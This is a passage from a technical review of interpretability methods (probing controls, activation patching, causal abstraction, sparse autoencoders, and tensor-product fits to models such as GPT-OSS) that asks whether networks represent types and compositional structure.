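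In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize selectivity for penalizing memorization, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives "love" the same label every time, whether noun or verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. A vector that identifies the word already supplies much of what the task requires.

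More recent controls target the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing only the position. One control therefore assigns each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled control. For types, the obvious shortcut is the variable's name, so a suitable control would assign each name a random type.

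### Information that the input already contains

Pimentel and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to probes of any size. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be a sentence, R the network's representation of it, and T the property of interest.

1. The network computes R from S alone, and processing cannot add information, so R contains no more information about T than S does.
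2. If no two sentences have the same representation, one could in principle recover S from R, so R contains no less information about T than S does.
3. The representation and the sentence therefore contain exactly the same amount of information about T.

The same argument applies to types. A type checker works from the program's text, so any activations that preserve the text contain all the types, even if the network has only copied its input. A powerful enough probe could do the type checking itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that on this view one should always use the most accurate probe, and that what we would learn from a perfect one is about the language rather than the network. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and better on dependency labels in all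 eleven, but by at most about 12%.

This objection still leaves the question of how easily the information can be extracted. A layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can extract a type that lies along one direction much more readily than a type that takes a compiler to work out. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is the better target and call for a rigorous definition of it.

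*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the vectors. With eight possible types and no probe, each label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 1,000 labels take 3,000 bits. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of one half, that label takes only 1 bit. The total must also include the information needed to train the probe, so the sender transmits a small first block without it, at 3 bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode and decode the next one, retrain, and so on. The total is small only if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples.

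On the first layer of ELMo, their probe reached 97.5% accuracy for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which holds the word vectors before any context enters, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code length was still shorter for the real ones (173 kilobits against 302). Code length doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information, but it does distinguish a regularity in the vectors from one that the probe had to build.

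### Untrained networks

Some of that regularity may be there before training. A layer with random weights mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours and usually preserves enough information for a probe to use. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer placed over the same word vectors. Training the upper layers barely improved accuracy, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe's accuracy on the untrained layer depended more on recognizing individual words.

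Code length also separates trained models from random ones. In Voita and Titov's comparison, encoding part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits with the first trained layer of ELMo and 294 with a random one. For the categories of whole phrases, the figures were 570 and 1,081. A probe for types needs the same baseline, a model of the same design with random weights. Otherwise we might credit training with information that any mixture of neighbouring tokens provides. In the declaration `int n`, for instance, the token next to `n` is its type.

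### Information that the network does not use

A property can pass all these checks and still have no effect on the output. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) discusses two such findings. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that probes can decode a property even when it is irrelevant to the network's task and is spread through the data as random noise. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on problems that combine several hidden variables. A probe could decode the variables from the model's activations, but the model succeeded on new combinations of them only when the researchers added a second network that received the decoded variables directly. Showing that a network uses a property requires editing the representation and checking whether the output changes.

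A failed probe is not conclusive either. Even when tuned for selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's probe with two hidden layers found 92.8% of the links between words, while their simplest probe found 91.0%. Some information about the trees may therefore have been present in a form that the simplest probe could not extract.

### Testing for a typing rule

*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) used eight output labels for the types of two programming languages. A probe with eight labels sorts vectors into eight groups. Its success shows that the groups are separable, but not how the network arrived at them, and at least two methods don't require the application rule. The network could memorize the types of familiar expressions, or it could copy the return type of the outermost function. For example, it could get Int for `inc (len s)` from the return type of `inc` alone, without using the argument.

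| Expression | Memorized list | Copied return type | Application rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inc (len s)`, familiar | Int | Int | Int |
| New combination of familiar types | no entry | correct type | correct type |
| `inc (inc (len s))`, deeper than before | no entry | Int | Int |
| `inc s` or `inc (inc s)` | no entry | Int | no type |

Success on new combinations and deeper nesting rules out a memorized list. Only ill-typed expressions distinguish copying from applying the typing rule, so a good design needs all three kinds of test.

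**New combinations.** With eight types there are 64 kinds of function from one type to another. Researchers could train the probe on 48 of them, chosen so that every type still occurs as both an input and an output, and test it on the other 16. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar test on image models, in which a probe trained on some combinations of visual concepts had to classify others. Pretrained models did better than one trained from scratch but still struggled, and all of them improved when the training combinations were more varied. A harder version would never use one of the types as an input during training. Only this version tests what the philosopher Robert Hadley, whose scheme Vegner and colleagues adopt, calls strong systematicity, the ability to handle a familiar item in a position where it has never occurred.

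**Deeper nesting.** *H-Probes* (2026) describes probes for the position of nodes in a tree, which were trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 and generalized to depths 3 and 4. A similar test for types should include some deeper expressions whose only mistake is at the innermost level, such as `inc (inc s)`. It should also include functions that build new types. If `wrap` puts any value in a list, then `wrap (wrap n)` is a list of lists of numbers. A probe with eight fixed labels may not have one for that type, so the probe would have to predict the type as a small tree instead.

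**Ill-typed expressions.** Here the probe predicts whether an argument fits its function. Of the 64 pairs of argument type and required type, 8 match. A linear probe that gets all the pairs right shows that the network's vector is more than the sum of one vector for each of the two types. With such a sum, the probe's score would be a number for the argument type plus a number for the required type, apart from a constant. The scores for String with String and Int with Int would then have the same total as the scores for the two mixed pairs. That is impossible if both matching scores are above zero and both mixed scores are below zero. If the probe also succeeds on types whose pairings were left out of its training data, memorizing the pairs can't explain its success.

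The closest existing work is on grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences classified a separate, artificial set almost perfectly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a probe may be trained on one grammatical phenomenon and tested on another, such as verb agreement. The probe succeeds only if it clearly outperforms probes trained on shuffled labels. Testing probes on programs is harder because ill-typed code is rare in published software, so a probe might detect only that an expression is unusual. The well-typed and ill-typed examples should therefore be chosen so that the model assigns them about equal probability.

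Testing a probe on examples from a different source can expose other shortcuts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that predicted language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on essays from other collections, apparently because they had relied on cues such as language and topic.

All these tests withhold combinations from the probe, but the network's training data may have included them. Success shows that the network encodes types uniformly, but it could have learned that encoding one combination at a time. To test whether the network has a general rule (condition 4), researchers must withhold the combinations from the network's training too. This is rarely possible with large pretrained models, since outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity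 may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

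## What do interventions and circuit analysis show?

Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe finds by changing some activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. However, several studies since 2023 have found that such an edit can have the predicted effect even when the hypothesis is wrong.

### Activation patching

The simplest edit is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

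1. We run the model on this sentence and save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
2. We run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the same component's output with the saved one.
3. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A whole component may carry many kinds of information at once. Researchers can also patch a single direction v of length 1:

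```
h_patched = h_Colosseum + (v·h_Eiffel − v·h_Colosseum) v
```

The dot product v·h measures how far a vector h extends along v. The formula replaces the Colosseum run's value along v with the Eiffel run's value and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Researchers can patch many components in turn to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim carries out a particular computation. One much-studied circuit, in the early language model GPT-2 Small, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". According to Makelov and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that mark the repeated name as the wrong answer. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then attend to the other name and copy it. The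 signal between the two groups mostly encodes a position, such as "not the second name", so the same circuit works for any pair of names.

### Matching a network to a program

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but we also want to know which program it carries out. In the theory of causal abstraction, a program describes a network correctly if we can match the program's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability research, which should keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about their models.

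The standard test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and our hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c in two steps:

```
S = a + b
output = S + c
```

Suppose also that we expect to find S in a particular vector in the middle of the network. We choose two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 7), for which the network normally outputs 6 and 13.

1. We run the program on the second input, which gives S = 2 + 4 = 6.
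2. We run it on the first input, but set S to 6. The output is 6 + 3 = 9.
3. We run the network on the second input and save the vector.
4. We run the network on the first input with the saved vector in place of its own. If the hypothesis is correct, the output is 9.

The two inputs differ by 1 in a, 2 in b and 4 in c, so every wrong output also has a clear interpretation. An output of 6 means that the network doesn't use the vector, and 8 means that the vector supplies only b. An output of 12 means that it supplies b and c, as we would expect if the network computed a + (b + c), and 13 means that it supplies all three. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs that match the program's, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

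However, the output would also be 9 if the vector held 2 and 4 separately and a later layer added them. Swapping the whole vector cannot rule this out, because the result is the same in both cases. If a probe cannot distinguish 1 + 2 from 0 + 3 in the vector, the network has probably replaced the two numbers with their sum. If it can, the vector may contain only the numbers, or both the numbers and their sum. A claim that a network combines parts by a rule (condition 4) therefore needs evidence about the combined result as well as the parts.

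### Subspaces, features and graphs

We assumed above that we knew where to look for S. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, finds the location automatically. The researcher chooses how many coordinates S may occupy. The method then rotates the network's vectors, swaps that many coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the program's as closely as possible. The location it finds is a linear subspace, which can involve all the neurons in a layer.

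Sparse autoencoders are small networks that can be trained without specifying a program in advance. They learn a set of directions and rebuild each activation vector as a sum of those directions, each multiplied by a strength, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. The directions are the same for all inputs, but most of the strengths are zero for any one input. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding the vector and the total strength used. The unit of analysis is a single direction, usually called a feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers amplified this feature, the model named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

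An attribution graph connects such features for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with sparse substitutes, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions are the graph's edges. The substitutes only approximate the original MLPs, so researchers check important edges by editing the features in the original model.

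### Patches that open an unused path

Distributed alignment search keeps any direction whose patch has the desired effect, whether or not the network normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

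Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

```
x = 1:             (1, 0, 1)
x = 5:             (5, 0, 5)
after the patch:   (3, 2, 1)
output:            0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5
```

The output is 5, as it would be if v carried x through the network. But the patch produced this output without changing the third unit, by using the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which never happens in a normal run.

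Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the margin by which the model scores the correct name above the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. They patched the MLP in layer 8, which plays almost no part in the known circuit, and the residual stream after that layer, which carries the signal about the names' positions.

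| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by distributed alignment search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had none of the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept nearly all of its effect.

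In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The three-unit example gives the first objection some force. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would make the misleading direction the faithful one, while one of the other two directions would become disconnected and the other unused. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. Removing the disconnected part is an easy additional check on any claim about a direction in an MLP, whichever definition one prefers.

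### Alignment maps that do the computing

The rotation in distributed alignment search is a simple kind of alignment map, a reversible transformation between the network's vectors and coordinates that match the program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task aligns perfectly with any program for that task. The main further assumptions are that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, and that every output can be reached from some vector at every layer.

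The addition example gives a rough idea of why this is possible.

1. The network's vector identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can work out a, b and c from it.
2. The map can then add a and b itself and store the result as S.
3. After a swap, the reverse map can choose any vector from which the rest of the network produces the required output.

The network never has to compute S. This resembles the objection of Pimentel and colleagues that a powerful probe can do the type checking itself. Pimentel also co-wrote this paper.

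Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task that requires predicting the indirect object. Their program has one variable, recording whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

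Another experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and checks whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps worked much worse in its third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the program's variables were harder to access there. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The choice of map can therefore affect where researchers locate a variable as well as which program they find.

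One response is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with Pythia, linear maps distinguished trained models from random ones fairly well, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly, but say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more faithful. Allowing only linear maps would also miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly.

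Researchers can also require the map to work on new material. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data will find one that generalizes. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. For claims about composition, the new material should include new combinations. McCoy and colleagues, whose edits move individual words between roles, include a test of this kind, using words in roles where they had not appeared in the data for the analysis.

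A third safeguard, also used with probes, is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. These safeguards work best together because a map could outperform the random baseline and still fail on new names.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

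In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for larger models. They fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a recognizable vector, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

The features themselves did differ. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores for the descriptions don't show what autoencoders find in trained models. A feature for the type Int would have to respond to many different variable names and expressions, so the range of tokens a feature responds to is more useful in a search for types than the quality of its description.

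Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the correct features when those features are known in advance. They made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as features do in real models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200. The failures therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's design. With unequal frequencies, all four found mainly the most common directions, so an autoencoder could easily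 miss a feature for a rarely used type.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random or nearly random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so the autoencoder could still learn a considerable amount. Even so, because the scores were so close, a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own units.

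### Several programs in one network

Suppose all these checks succeed and a program matches a network perfectly. Another program may still match it just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different programs can do this, for example:

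```
(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

Both give the same outputs, but their intermediate results differ. For example, only the first computes whether both inputs are 1.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by removing units and connections in every possible way. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The units of each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate programs and tested where each program's variables could be located in the network. Both programs matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

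Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between program variables and units.

XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has few outputs to match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

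One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as researchers state their purpose. This reply is less satisfactory for the question of internal languages, because the two XOR programs imply different answers about which parts the network computes. Stricter criteria may help, such as requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and show that the components their explanation leaves out have no effect.

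### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a related problem in 1982. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers can't show whether they were following the rule for plus or quus.

Interventions on a network face the same difficulty. If we test (a + b) + c using only numbers and sums below 57, every interchange intervention that fits plus also fits quus. We can distinguish the two by trying 57, but another variant could first differ from addition at 58 or at a million. Similarly, a network could follow the application rule on every expression we test but assign the type Int to everything nested more than ten levels deep. A finite set of interventions always fits many grammars that differ on untested expressions.

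Preferring simpler programs can narrow the choice. It favors plus over quus, because plus has no exception, but it did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. Choosing the simplest program could also lead to the wrong explanation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a rule with a depth limit may describe it more accurately than a simpler rule without one.

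Errors can distinguish programs that give identical answers when everything works. Suppose a network becomes unreliable whenever an intermediate sum exceeds 20. The programs (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) then predict mistakes on different inputs:

| Input (a, b, c) | Correct answer | a + b | b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 8, −6) | 17 | 23 | 2 |
| (−6, 15, 8) | 17 | 9 | 23 |

If the network fails only on the first input, it probably adds a and b first. Failing only on the second suggests that it adds b and c first. A typing hypothesis should likewise predict which expressions a model will misclassify.

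Researchers can also test a rule on deeper expressions. They can choose the rule using expressions up to depth three, write down what it predicts for depths four and five, and only then run the network on those. The predictions should cover interventions too, such as the effect of exchanging the type of the innermost argument. Each correct prediction eliminates every grammar that differs from the rule at that depth. A defender of another grammar can always move the difference one level deeper, but only after seeing the result, whereas the general rule predicted it. To cover expressions that nobody has run, researchers would have to derive the rule from the network's weights.

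## Are learned representations built from parts bound to roles?

Smolensky introduced tensor products as a way for networks to store structured expressions. Since 2018, he and his colleagues have tested whether trained networks store expressions this way, using a method called DISCOVER. They fit the tensor product formula to a network's vectors, replace those vectors with the fitted ones, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

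### Fitting the formula to a network

Suppose a network reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and the second half, the decoder, turns that vector into the reversed list.

1. The researchers train the network and record the encoder's vector for each list.
2. They choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every letter in a list.
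3. They fit W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to the recorded vectors. This adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
4. For new lists, they calculate a vector from the formula and feed it to the decoder.
5. They count how often the decoder still produces the entire correct output. This share is the approximation accuracy.

The main role schemes assign the following roles to the letters of Q M Z C:

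| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The bag of words records which letters occur but not where, so it serves as the hypothesis that the network encodes no structure.

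The formula could easily fail to fit, because nothing in the design of an ordinary encoder enforces the equations it implies. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

### Early results and learned roles

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) first applied the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The networks had learned to copy lists of up to six digits. For networks that read from left to right, the approximation was over 99% accurate with bidirectional roles, 87% with left-to-right roles and 11% with right-to-left roles. Other networks received each list with a tree that grouped the digits, and only roles based on tree positions fitted them well. No role scheme fitted the networks that read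 in both directions, but these copied only 83% of lists correctly.

The same researchers found much less structure in four models that encode English sentences. Bag-of-words roles approximated the models about as well as any other scheme on most tasks, with a partial exception for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the original vector from a model called SPINN 76% of the time with tree roles, compared with 58% with bag-of-words roles. The researchers suggest that the usual training tasks for such models may not require enough structure.

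Soulos and colleagues removed the need to choose the roles in advance. Their network had learned SCAN, an artificial task in which commands such as "jump opposite left" become sequences of actions (turn left, turn left, jump), and it translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. They trained a second network to give each word one of 50 roles, or a blend of them, without specifying what the roles should mean. The approximation accuracy was 94.83% with these learned roles, compared with 44.00% for the best hand-made scheme, which was based on neighbours. Allowing only one role per word and refitting the formula gave 92.44%.

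The learned roles were clearly connected to the task. One occurred only with the word "and". Another always went to the last word of a command before "after", where "twice" or "thrice" would appear. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these rules exactly matched the second network's assignments for 98.7% of test commands.

### Letter lists in four architectures

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of networks. They trained multi-layer perceptrons, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave letters from the two ends (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). A standard transformer can keep each letter in a separate vector, so in the second kind the decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors, which had to hold the entire list.

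Bidirectional roles fitted all twelve combinations of architecture and task, with an average approximation accuracy of 0.973 for the single-vector transformer that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other eleven. Left-to-right roles generally worked better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, even a bag of words fitted reasonably well.

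The bidirectional scheme gave a better fit than the neighbour scheme for all twelve combinations, even though it has only 21 roles and the neighbour scheme has 729. The number of roles alone therefore doesn't explain these differences.

### What a period contains

A large language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so there is no obvious single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the period at the end might summarize the sentence. They tested this in seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the period's vector alone.

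The decoders reconstructed every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". They typically reconstructed more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complex sentences exactly. The researchers then replaced the periods' vectors with fitted ones. When the fitted vectors used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders still reconstructed all the simple sentences. For lists, fitted vectors with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the models' own vectors.

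For complex sentences, bidirectional roles worked substantially better than roles based on grammatical position. This is surprising, since Hewitt and Manning had found syntax trees in the geometry of language models. McCoy and colleagues suspected that bidirectional roles did better because the decoders had to output the words in order, so they trained new decoders to output syntax trees, but bidirectional roles still fitted best. The periods seem to record mainly word order, from which a decoder can derive the grammar.

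Attention by itself could produce some of this structure. Suppose the weight that each head at the period gives to an earlier token depends only on that token's position. The combined output of the heads is then a linear transformation of

```
x₁ ⊗ α₁ + x₂ ⊗ α₂ + … + xₙ ⊗ αₙ
```

where xⱼ is the vector of token j and αⱼ lists the weights that the different heads give it. This is a tensor product representation with αⱼ as the role vector. In real models the weights also depend on content, but a transformer with random weights would show how much of the structure comes from training.

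The decoders also have the same weakness as probes. They show that a period's vector contains the sentence, but not that the language model uses that information.

### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

For this reason, McCoy and colleagues next used a language model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, as its own decoder. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs whose output it had to predict, and three ways of rewriting English sentences (into the passive, into the present tense, and as a question). At all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors of every input token that differed between problems and of the formatting tokens that followed. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the substitute vectors.

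In the best role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. A role combines the position of the earlier token with that of the current one. For example, in "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" has one role in the vector at "poet", which it describes, and a different role in the vector at "spy", which it doesn't describe.

With this scheme, the accuracy of GPT-OSS stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, with the largest difference in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the vectors probably combine information about several tokens. The comparison counted only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes with the substitutes, for example on syllogisms, where it normally gets only 76% right.

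The formula also limits what the substitutes can contain. For 7 + −6 × 3, it adds separate terms for the 6 and the 3, and the term for the 6 is the same whatever number comes next. No term represents the product, −18, because it depends on both numbers. GPT-OSS can still answer correctly because it can work out the result at the tokens where its answer begins, and the researchers did not replace those vectors. The experiment therefore shows how the model can store the parts of a problem, but not how it combines them.

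### Constituent surgery

A stricter test edits one part of a vector and leaves the rest alone. Soulos and colleagues introduced such edits under the name constituent surgery. To replace the cats in "cats chase dogs" with birds, one edits the network's own vector h using the fitted terms:

```
h_edited = h − W(cats ⊗ subject) + W(birds ⊗ subject)
```

If the network uses this structure, it should respond as though the input had been "birds chase dogs". In the SCAN network, such an edit changed the output for "jump opposite left" into the output for "jump around left". Long series of these edits also produced the expected outputs with high accuracy.

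Surgery on GPT-OSS has to cover many vectors, because later tokens also contain the changed word. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors at "spy" and at every token after it, across the layers. They tried 31 kinds of edits, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 0.903. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Success rate |
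|---|---|
| Change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Change which variable it passes to the function | 0.96 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
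| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Almost all of these are above the average, so some other kinds must have worked less well. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks implement symbol systems only approximately.

Constituent surgery is less vulnerable than distributed alignment search to the unused paths that Makelov and colleagues described, because its edits come from a fit optimized only to reproduce the network's vectors, not to change the network's output.

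When McCoy and colleagues edited only the changed word's vectors, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and spread the sentence's structure over several tokens.

These edits might have changed only a word's place in the order, so the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
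- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, making the librarian popular instead of the tutor moves the adjective from fifth to eighth place. Grammatically, the adjective moves from a phrase inside the subject to the object in the first sentence, and from the object to a phrase modifying the object in the second. If the edits only changed word order, each should also work on the other sentence. With prepositional phrases like these, the correct edits worked at least 94% of the time and the swapped ones at most 7%. With relative clauses, the correct edits worked at least 98% of the time and the swapped ones between 0 and 61%. The edits therefore depend on grammar, though those for relative clauses may partly depend on word order too.

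### Pairs missing from the fit

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that a network combines fillers and roles systematically. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can give each filler-role pair an unrelated vector. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with DISCOVER, which closely fitted an artificial encoder that had a random vector for every pair.

They withheld some pairs from the fit to distinguish the two cases. In the letter experiments, for example, the fitting data never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. They then tested the fitted formula on lists such as A M C D Q W. If the network's vectors were unsystematic, the formula could at best put M, Q and W in their places and guess the order of the other three letters. There are 3! = 6 orders, so the guess would be right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

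The artificial encoder failed this test completely, but another one, built from true tensor products, passed. When several pairs were missing, all the trained letter networks except the interleaving transformer scored well above the baseline on average. So did the period vectors of all seven language models, except in the earliest layers.

The result depends on an extra penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. When the researchers chose its strength, they tried period vectors from three models with five pairs missing. Accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, compared with a baseline of 1/120. In the same kind of trial with GPT-OSS and two pairs missing, the results were:

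| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Code execution and the three rewriting tasks | 1.00 |
| Syllogisms | 0.94 |
| Baseline | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 0.43 |

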